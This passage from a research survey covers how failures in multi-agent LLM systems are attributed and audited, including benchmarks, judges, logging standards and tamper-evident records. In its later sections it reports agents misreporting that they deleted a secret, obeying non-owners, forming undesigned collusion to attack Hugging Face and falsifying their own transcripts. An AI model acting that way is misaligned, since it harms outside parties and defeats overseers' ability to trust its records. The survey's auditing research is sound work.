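| GPT-4o mini | 5.3 → 12.4 | 47.4 → 45.0 | 2.1 → 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.0 → 13.1 | 42.3 → 42.9 | 3.4 → 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.9 → 13.3 | 55.6 → 43.3 | 7.3 → 7.4 |
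| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1 → 12.9 | 53.1 → 49.1 | 6.8 → 7.3 |

VerifyMAS improved the identification of failure types for all eight models tested, but five of the eight became worse at naming the agent responsible. On a second benchmark, Aegis-Bench, agent scores rose for every model, by 8 to 22 points. Scores for identifying both the agent and the failure type were very low for every model on both benchmarks. Even after training on examples from Aegis-Bench, the best VerifyMAS model had a combined score of only 12.2% on that benchmark.

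A comparison by Qiao and colleagues suggests that the error-first order contributes less to the gains than they say. They tested several procedures with Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the scores over both benchmarks. Without written reasoning, naming the type of failure first scored 11.8 and naming the agent first scored 12.4. With reasoning, the first score rose to 14.1 and the second stayed at 12.4. VerifyMAS scored 18.8, so most of its advantage probably comes from testing explicit statements against the trace.

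### Giving the judge the topology

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, argues that how agents collaborate affects which failures people can observe and trace to their source, and notes that earlier surveys have hardly explored this link. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of the link by telling a model that diagnoses failures how the agents were connected.

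In one example, agents build a tool for transferring files and read each other's messages in a shared pool. The reviewer asks for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead writes tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepts them. Each message looks reasonable when read with the one before it. But a judge that knows the tester could read the reviewer's request has a reason to check whether the tester acted on it.

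Their system, MAScope, works from the trace alone if nobody has recorded the topology:

1. A program shortens the trace to about 4,000 tokens and replaces the agents' names with placeholders.
2. A language model lists up to 24 relations between agents, such as control, feedback or a read from a shared pool, and cites the passages that support each one.
3. A program rejects relations that the passages don't support. If it rejects too many, the model gets one chance to repair them.
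4. A model and a set of fixed rules use the remaining relations to choose one of four topologies.
5. A judge reads the trace, the topology, a description of its typical failures, and how often each MAST failure mode occurred in earlier runs with that topology. It then marks each of the 14 modes as present or absent.

Liu and colleagues tested the judge on 851 runs and averaged its F1 over the 14 modes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the true topology and the accompanying information raised the score of a small model they call gpt-mini from 0.173 to 0.350, and that of the stronger GPT-5.4 from 0.372 to 0.399. When MAScope worked out the topology itself, gpt-mini scored 0.346. A developer can reuse the topology for every run of the same system, and Liu and colleagues estimate that diagnosing 1,000 runs this way costs about 6% as much as using GPT-5.4.

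The doubled score is weaker evidence about topology than it looks. In these runs, all the chains come from ChatDev, all the hubs from Magentic and all the shared pools from MetaGPT, so the failure rates given to the judge may reflect the framework rather than the topology. (The labels are also open to dispute, since Yang and colleagues describe MetaGPT as a chain.) Information about which failures are common overall might also improve a judge's score, and the published gain doesn't separate that effect from the effect of topology. On a second set of 961 runs, with inserted faults and other combinations of framework and topology, gpt-mini improved only from 0.304 to 0.321 and GPT-5.4 only from 0.320 to 0.356.

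A third set of 408 runs tests more cleanly whether structure affects traceability, because all four topologies use the same code and log format. In this set, MAScope only had to recover the topology from the trace, and the last column shows how often it succeeded. The failures in the middle column come from all three sets.

| Topology | Failures associated with it | Topology recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
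| Hub with workers | Stopping too early, missing or wrong checks | 89 |
| Chain | Agents withhold information or ignore it | 87 |
| Peers without a hub | Agents step outside their roles | 73 |
| Shared message pool | Departures from the specification, inconsistency, actions that don't match the reasoning | 57 |

The shared pool was hardest to recognise, probably because a read from it may leave no message, whereas a hub's messages show who gave work to whom. But MAScope recognised 99% of the shared pools in the MetaGPT runs, so how easy a run is to reconstruct depends on the format of the log as well as how the agents are arranged.

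These tests show that structure affects how easily a judge can reconstruct which agents influenced which. They don't measure whether MAScope finds the right agent or step, because MAScope outputs only types of failure. Nobody has yet shown, using the same tasks and log format, that one topology leads to more accurate attribution than another.

### Warning signs during a debate

In a debate, there may be no single agent to blame. If four of five agents start with the wrong answer, correcting one of them still leaves a wrong majority. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* therefore sorts failures by what happens between agents. It starts from 3,211 failed debates on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, and groups their failures into six categories:

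- *Reasoning*: agents misread the question or rely on an unsupported assumption.
- *Communication*: agents don't deliberate properly, for example when nobody presses an objection.
- *Consensus*: agents agree too early or keep changing the majority answer.
- *Recovery*: agents see a correction and don't act on it.
- *Coordination*: the way the group is organised, such as its moderator, fails.
- *Tools and evidence*: agents ignore or misuse what a tool or a document shows.

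The study also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly, and 91% of them contained at least one error. The table shows which errors distinguish failed debates from successful ones.

| Error | Successful debates (%) | Failed debates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Tools and evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Consensus | 51 | 93 |
| Recovery | 37 | 94 |
| Agreeing too early | 20 | 71 |
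| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8 | 60 |

Agents made reasoning errors equally often in both groups, so the outcome depended mainly on whether the agents corrected them. Part of the recovery row is true almost by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered. The rows on early agreement and wrong views are more informative.

Debates often go wrong in the second round. In the first round, agents mostly make individual mistakes. After they read each other's answers, reasoning errors become less common and consensus errors more common. About 61% of all debates in the collection began with a wrong majority, and only a third of those recovered.

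Giving the team better evidence had more effect than changing its size or structure. On questions that combine several facts, access to a document search lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference, and neither did adding a hierarchy or explicit roles.

The study then tested whether a small statistical model could predict three of these errors one round before they began. The test used 304 debates, half of them correct. The model used only changes in the agents' answers and confidence, not what they wrote. The study counted a warning only if it came before the error.

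| Error | Warnings that were right (%) | Errors caught (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without any warnings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 60 | 69 | 66 | 56 |
| Failing to recover after a disagreement | 52 | 70 | 58 | 55 |
| Failing to recover after an "unknown" answer | 88 | 74 | 89 | 69 |

Only the last of these warnings is reliable enough to act on automatically. The very high recall claimed in the study's introduction is for simple rules, such as warning whenever the agents disagree. That rule caught 97% of early agreements, but it also gave warnings in nearly every debate.

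False alarms become a bigger problem when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor for single agents that compares the model's internal activity during a run with its activity in successful runs. They set it to flag 10% of good runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, their published precision implies that it flags about 32 of the failures along with 95 good runs, so about one alert in four is right. If only 10 runs fail, about one alert in 17 is right. Such a monitor can help a developer choose which runs to read first, but its alerts alone can't establish which runs failed.

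### How reliable the labels and judges are

Accuracy scores for failure attribution depend on the labels, which sometimes mostly reflect a convention. In the airline and retail runs, where most failures were omissions, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right up to 96% of the time. A judge that used a Mistral model was right in only 41% of one set of airline runs. When they defined the decisive step of an omission for the judge as the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose to 85%. Its original errors evidently came from choosing an earlier cause, rather than from an inability to follow the run. On failures where replay could confirm a point of no return, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

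Researchers can get more reliable labels by causing failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to the original benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. The researchers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, insert an error and let the run continue. They keep the run only if its outcome changes from success to failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The failure can then be traced to the inserted error rather than to an earlier step. This avoids most disputes about the label, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a method that finds them may do worse on real failures.

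People agree more on the broad category of a failure than on its detailed type. For the debate taxonomy, three annotators labelled each of 200 failed runs. Their sets of labels overlapped by 82% for the six broad categories and 73% for the detailed types. The automatic labels matched the final human ones with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.84, respectively. These figures support the broad comparisons between failed and successful debates, but they don't show that a model can find the step where a failure began.

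Agreement can be higher when the question is simpler and the judge can test its answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* studied failures on a software engineering benchmark, which may be caused by the agent or by a flaw in the task, such as a faulty test. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.93. The best automatic judge, GPT-5.2 Codex, could run code and tests, and reached 0.83 agreement with them. Not every model benefited from being able to run code.

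Judges that only read a run's text can fail badly even at deciding whether the run succeeded. In the airline and retail tasks, a Mistral judge called 99% of runs failures, and its probabilities separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. A successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite message and differ only in the database.

Weaker judges in the software study erred more systematically, too often attributing the agent's failures to the task and writing plausible justifications for what the agent had done. A developer who trusted them would rewrite sound tests and leave the faulty agent unchanged.

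## Designing systems whose failures can be audited

A judge can assess a failure only from the trace, and developers decide what the trace will record before the first run. They usually choose an arrangement of agents for its score, but a system that scores well may leave too little evidence to establish what failed, where and why. To make a system auditable, developers have to choose its connections, checks and logs partly for the evidence they leave.

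### What an auditor needs

Someone who investigates a run afterwards needs at least five things:

- *The connections in force*: which agents could read whose output in each round.
- *Each agent's setup*: its instructions, its tools and the exact version of its model at the time.
- *Every message*: who wrote it, who received it, and the full text that the receiving model read.
- *The result of every check*: what the check compared, and whether the output passed.
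- *Every override*: who released an output after a failed check, and for what reason.

Many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it read. The two can differ if a program shortened the history before passing it on. The Who&When benchmark has this gap. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that developers can't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone in at least 21% of the benchmark's 184 failed runs.

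Researchers built a benchmark of 220 failed runs with fuller records, then removed parts of those records. The table shows how often an agent that could search the trace and had the task's correct answer found the cause of the failure. "Setup" here means the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

| Record | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66 | 30 |
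| Without the setup | 57 | 23 |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Without either | 54 | 17 |

The complete record nearly doubled step accuracy, but the judge still named the wrong step in 70% of runs. The study didn't measure time, so it doesn't show that fuller records make diagnosis faster. Fuller records also give the investigator more to search.

A record can be good enough to detect a failure but almost useless for locating it. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs of workflows that update a ticket, a document or an order. In each run, one component picks a reference to the wrong item. Because the reference is valid, the later steps work normally until one updates the wrong item and a final check reports the mismatch.

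Five language models given the complete record named the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of runs, depending on the model. When the records kept the type, status and order of events but little of their content, the models still detected nearly every fault. However, they identified the step where it began in at most 0.5% of runs (about one of the 216).

Removing only the chosen reference and its type lowered step accuracy to zero for every model. The test's design explains part of this, because the runs come in pairs that differ only in where the fault began. Without those two fields, both runs in a pair look identical, so no judge could get more than half of the runs right. Real failures may leave other clues, but the lost image in the deployment pipeline has the same pattern, because one valid value replaces another and nothing breaks afterwards.

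When a record fits two possible origins of a failure equally well, the right answer is that the cause is unknown. Zhu and Pu tested whether models would give this answer when prompted to check the evidence first. The rate of unsupported answers fell by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three models, but the other two named a single origin every time. An incomplete record can therefore lead a model to confidently blame the wrong agent.

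### Current standards for agent records

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does, and its maintainers are extending it to agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require each entry to include the operation and the model's provider. Each entry must also include the agent's name and version and the requested model, when these are available. The conventions recommend recording the model that answered, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613".

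Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the agent's instructions and the messages its model reads are recorded only if a developer turns this on, so a developer who keeps the defaults loses much of what an auditor needs. Zhu and Pu included an "OpenTelemetry-compatible" record among those with almost no step accuracy, but they used a narrow selection of fields, so their result doesn't apply to a system that records the optional ones. The conventions are also still in development, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry, which reports that they now have their own repository.

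Formal standards are at a similar stage. ISO, the international standards body, has listed ISO/IEC 24970, on event logging in AI systems, as "under publication", and a European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is in draft. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, wrote in June that both serve Article 12 of the EU AI Act, on record-keeping, and that neither was final. The European draft has sections on what counts as an event, general principles for logging and how to identify the events to record.

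### A record that locates the lost image

Suppose the deployment pipeline had kept such a record, and its developers had added a check that compares the two images. The setup lists two connections, from the manager to the engineer and from the auditor to the engineer, and one round of messages. All three agents use the same version of one model. The rest of the record might look like this, with invented details:

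| Entry | Source | Content | What the source read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager, instructions v3 | Hard requirement R1: use image app:2.1 | List of verified images |
| 2 | Auditor, instructions v5 | Use image app:1.9 | Security scan |
| 3 | Engineer, instructions v2 | Manifest with image app:1.9 | Entries 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Validity test | Passed | Entry 3 |
| 5 | Image comparison | Failed: app:1.9 doesn't match R1 | Entries 1 and 3 |
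| 6 | Operator on duty | Released the manifest, because "the auditor's image is safer" | Entry 5 |

An investigator starts at entry 3, where the wrong image first appears in the manifest, and looks at what the engineer read. That includes entry 1, which contains R1, so the requirement reached the engineer and was lost in that step. If entry 1 were missing from the last column, the cause would be a missing connection or the program that assembles the engineer's prompt. If entry 1 didn't name an image, the manager would be the cause. With only a log of outputs, an investigator couldn't tell whether the engineer ignored the requirement or never received it.

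Entry 6 makes responsibility harder to assign. Chen and colleagues treat a mistake as recoverable while a later agent or person still has the explicit job of catching it, and for them the decisive step is the one where that chance is missed. By their definition, the operator's override is decisive here. In the original pipeline, the engineer's step would be decisive because nobody had the job of comparing the images. Under the more common definition, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. That is the engineer's step, or the auditor's if naming another image counts as a mistake. An outsider can apply either definition only if the record includes the override.

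The last column shows what the engineer read, but not why it chose app:1.9. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, separates evidence that supports a decision from anything that influenced it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. An investigator could test the influence of the auditor's message by rerunning entry 3 without it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the ability to rerun parts of a failed run raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

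### What each arrangement lets an auditor see

The arrangement affects where the evidence is and what remains hard to establish even with a good log:

| Arrangement | Where to look | What remains hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | One separate trace per agent | Whether the agents really were separate |
| Chain | The first output without the requirement | Whether unclear wording earlier caused the loss |
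| Hub with workers | The orchestrator's messages | Whether the orchestrator's summary matches a worker's report |
| Hub with peer links | The orchestrator's messages and all peer messages | Who decided something the workers settled among themselves |
| All-to-all | Every message in every round | Which of several similar messages changed an agent's answer |
| Merging branches | Everything the merging agent read | Why it kept one input and dropped another |

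In a hub, every assignment and report passes through the orchestrator, so a developer can put one check there and an auditor can start with one log. The orchestrator is also a single point of failure. If it leaves the image requirement out of its assignments, no worker receives it, and each worker's trace looks correct.

Peer links spread responsibility for a failure across several workers. Suppose one worker suggests the wrong image, a second agrees and a third writes it into the manifest. Any of them could have objected, so even a complete record would not show clearly who was at fault. Each extra link also adds messages for the auditor to examine.

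Information lost at a merge point is the hardest to detect, because the output is one finished text with no sign of what is missing. To find the loss, an auditor has to compare that text with every input.

The available data don't show that these differences affect a judge's accuracy. With complete records, the searching agent used by Chen and colleagues found the right step in 30.6% of failed runs from teams assembled for each task, 30.8% of those from a fixed team with an orchestrator, and 29.6% of those from a single agent. The systems worked on partly different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

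### Repeating requirements where branches merge

Mazumder and colleagues, whose AgentCollabBench showed how often merging agents drop a requirement, suggest that these agents should explicitly repeat the constraints they receive. They leave the test to future work. One way to do it would be to number every hard requirement and make the engineer fill in a short list before it writes the manifest:

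| Requirement | From | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: use image app:2.1 | Manager | Kept or rejected | Required if rejected |

A few lines of code can then check that every number in the incoming messages also appears in the list. If R1 is missing, the program sends the list back. If the engineer rejects R1 in favour of the auditor's image, a person can see the conflict and settle it before anything reaches the servers.

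The engineer might mark R1 as kept in the list and still write app:1.9 into the manifest, so the developer also needs the image comparison. The program can't detect the omission of a requirement that no sender numbered, and an agent with fifty requirements might copy them all without considering any. In the split mazes, an instruction to write out the combined information barely changed the score. Repeating the requirements may therefore help the auditor, who gets a written decision about each one, more than it improves the manifest.

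### Two weeks with six agents

In a fixed pipeline, the developers at least know the instructions and the members of the team. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied a looser system in *Agents of Chaos*. Six agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6, ran continuously for two weeks. Each had email, persistent memory, control of its own virtual computer and access to a chat server that it shared with people and other agents. Twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

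Several of the eleven main cases concern the reliability of a record:

- An agent reset its email account at the request of someone who wasn't its owner, and reported that it had deleted a secret. The data were still recoverable.
- An outsider got an agent to store a link to a set of rules that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked.
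- An agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, took them for those of another copy of itself and began posting source code to compare the two.

An auditor who relied on the first agent's report would believe the secret was gone, so the record needs to include both the account's actual state and the agent's description of it. In the second case, a log that stored only the link wouldn't show which rules the agent had read that day. The agents could also edit their own instruction files, so a copy from the start of the study might not match the instructions an agent had when it later made a mistake.

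In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor controlled the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they confirmed their decision by asking the chat account that the email had called into question, and each treated the other's agreement as extra support. Someone auditing a list of approvals would see two checks, and would need a record of sources to see that both depended on the same account.

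Shapira and colleagues conclude that failures compound when agents interact and that responsibility becomes harder to trace. They ask whether the fault for the reset email account lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access limits, the developers of the agent software or the company that trained the model. A technical record can establish what each of them did or allowed, but not how to divide the blame.

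The study gives examples of what can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the scheduling software often failed. The study didn't compare these agents with agents kept apart, so it can't measure how much the interaction amplified errors. Interaction also sometimes helped, as when one agent warned another that a researcher's request looked like manipulation and the two agreed to be more careful.

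### Connections that nobody designed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation was designed to have no connections between the agents. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done.

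METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared service. Between July 8 and July 13, they posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The actual topology was very different from the designed one. A board that all 1,200 agents can read allows up to about 1.4 million connections (1,200 × 1,199). A partial hierarchy also formed. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and other agents passed on parts of their work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the first agent.

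An auditor can derive the actual topology from a record of what each agent read:

actual connections = {(i, j) : agent j read something that agent i wrote}

Two agents have an undesigned connection if information passes between them but the designed topology doesn't link them. Finding these connections requires a record of shared files, memory and services as well as official messages.

The investigators used the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents to reconstruct the order of the main events, how the agents divided up the work, and what reasoning they gave for joining the attack. Having both sources also let them check the transcripts for gaps. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. METR concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

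Other parts of the record were weaker. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because of resets. About 7% contained actions that the agents had deliberately falsified. The ones METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out that agents had also deleted or changed records without leaving a trace. OpenAI supplied the data, set the period to investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted.

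Developers can make later changes to a log detectable by storing in each entry a fingerprint h of the entry and of the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a function whose output changes if any part of its input changes. Someone who alters entry 3 would have to recompute every later fingerprint, and the latest one would then no longer match a copy kept elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found few reports of such protection in the systems they surveyed. The fingerprints can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, so a program outside the agents' control has to record what they do.

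*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which Mazumder and colleagues cite, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The lost image is an example of miscoordination because the agents shared a task but failed to combine what they knew. An auditor can find such a failure by tracing one requirement through the designed connections. The agents on the message board cooperated in ways their developers didn't want, which is closer to collusion. A record of only the designed connections would have missed this cooperation.

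Even a complete record of the run wouldn't explain why the models behaved this way. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### What the records cost

Storage is a manageable cost if developers avoid copying the same text repeatedly. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, adds 500 tokens to its history in each and reads the whole history every time. A log of every input would contain

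500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 250 million tokens

or about a gigabyte of text. If the log stores each message once and lists only the numbers of the messages that the agent read, it needs about 500,000 tokens plus the lists.

Logging makes privacy harder to protect, because the most useful fields can also be the most sensitive. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* refused to reveal a Social Security number and then forwarded an email thread that contained it. A complete log would hold another copy of the number. A developer can instead store a fingerprint (a hash) of each sensitive value and compare fingerprints to check whether the value changed from one message to the next, without revealing it. Fingerprints of short numbers need a secret key, since anyone could otherwise compute the fingerprint of every possible number until one matched.

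*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) takes another approach, for cases where no log exists. It proposes building traceability into the generated text so that an auditor can tell which agent produced it. This method wouldn't explain the lost image, because an omission leaves no text to trace.

Logging can also slow each step slightly if an agent must wait until its last action is safely recorded. If the program stores entries in the background instead, a crash can erase the last few, which may be the ones that explain the crash. A developer could make the agent wait only before actions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a manifest.

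Reading the transcripts may take more effort than any other part of an audit. Many of those that METR examined were millions of tokens long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read 5 million tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in usage credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data in a draft figure, and the agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

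A better-organised record reduces this problem. The graphs that Bakish and colleagues built from traces helped a judge find the decisive step more often. An index by requirement would help in much the same way for the deployment pipeline, since an investigator could look up R1 and read only the entries that mention it or should have mentioned it.
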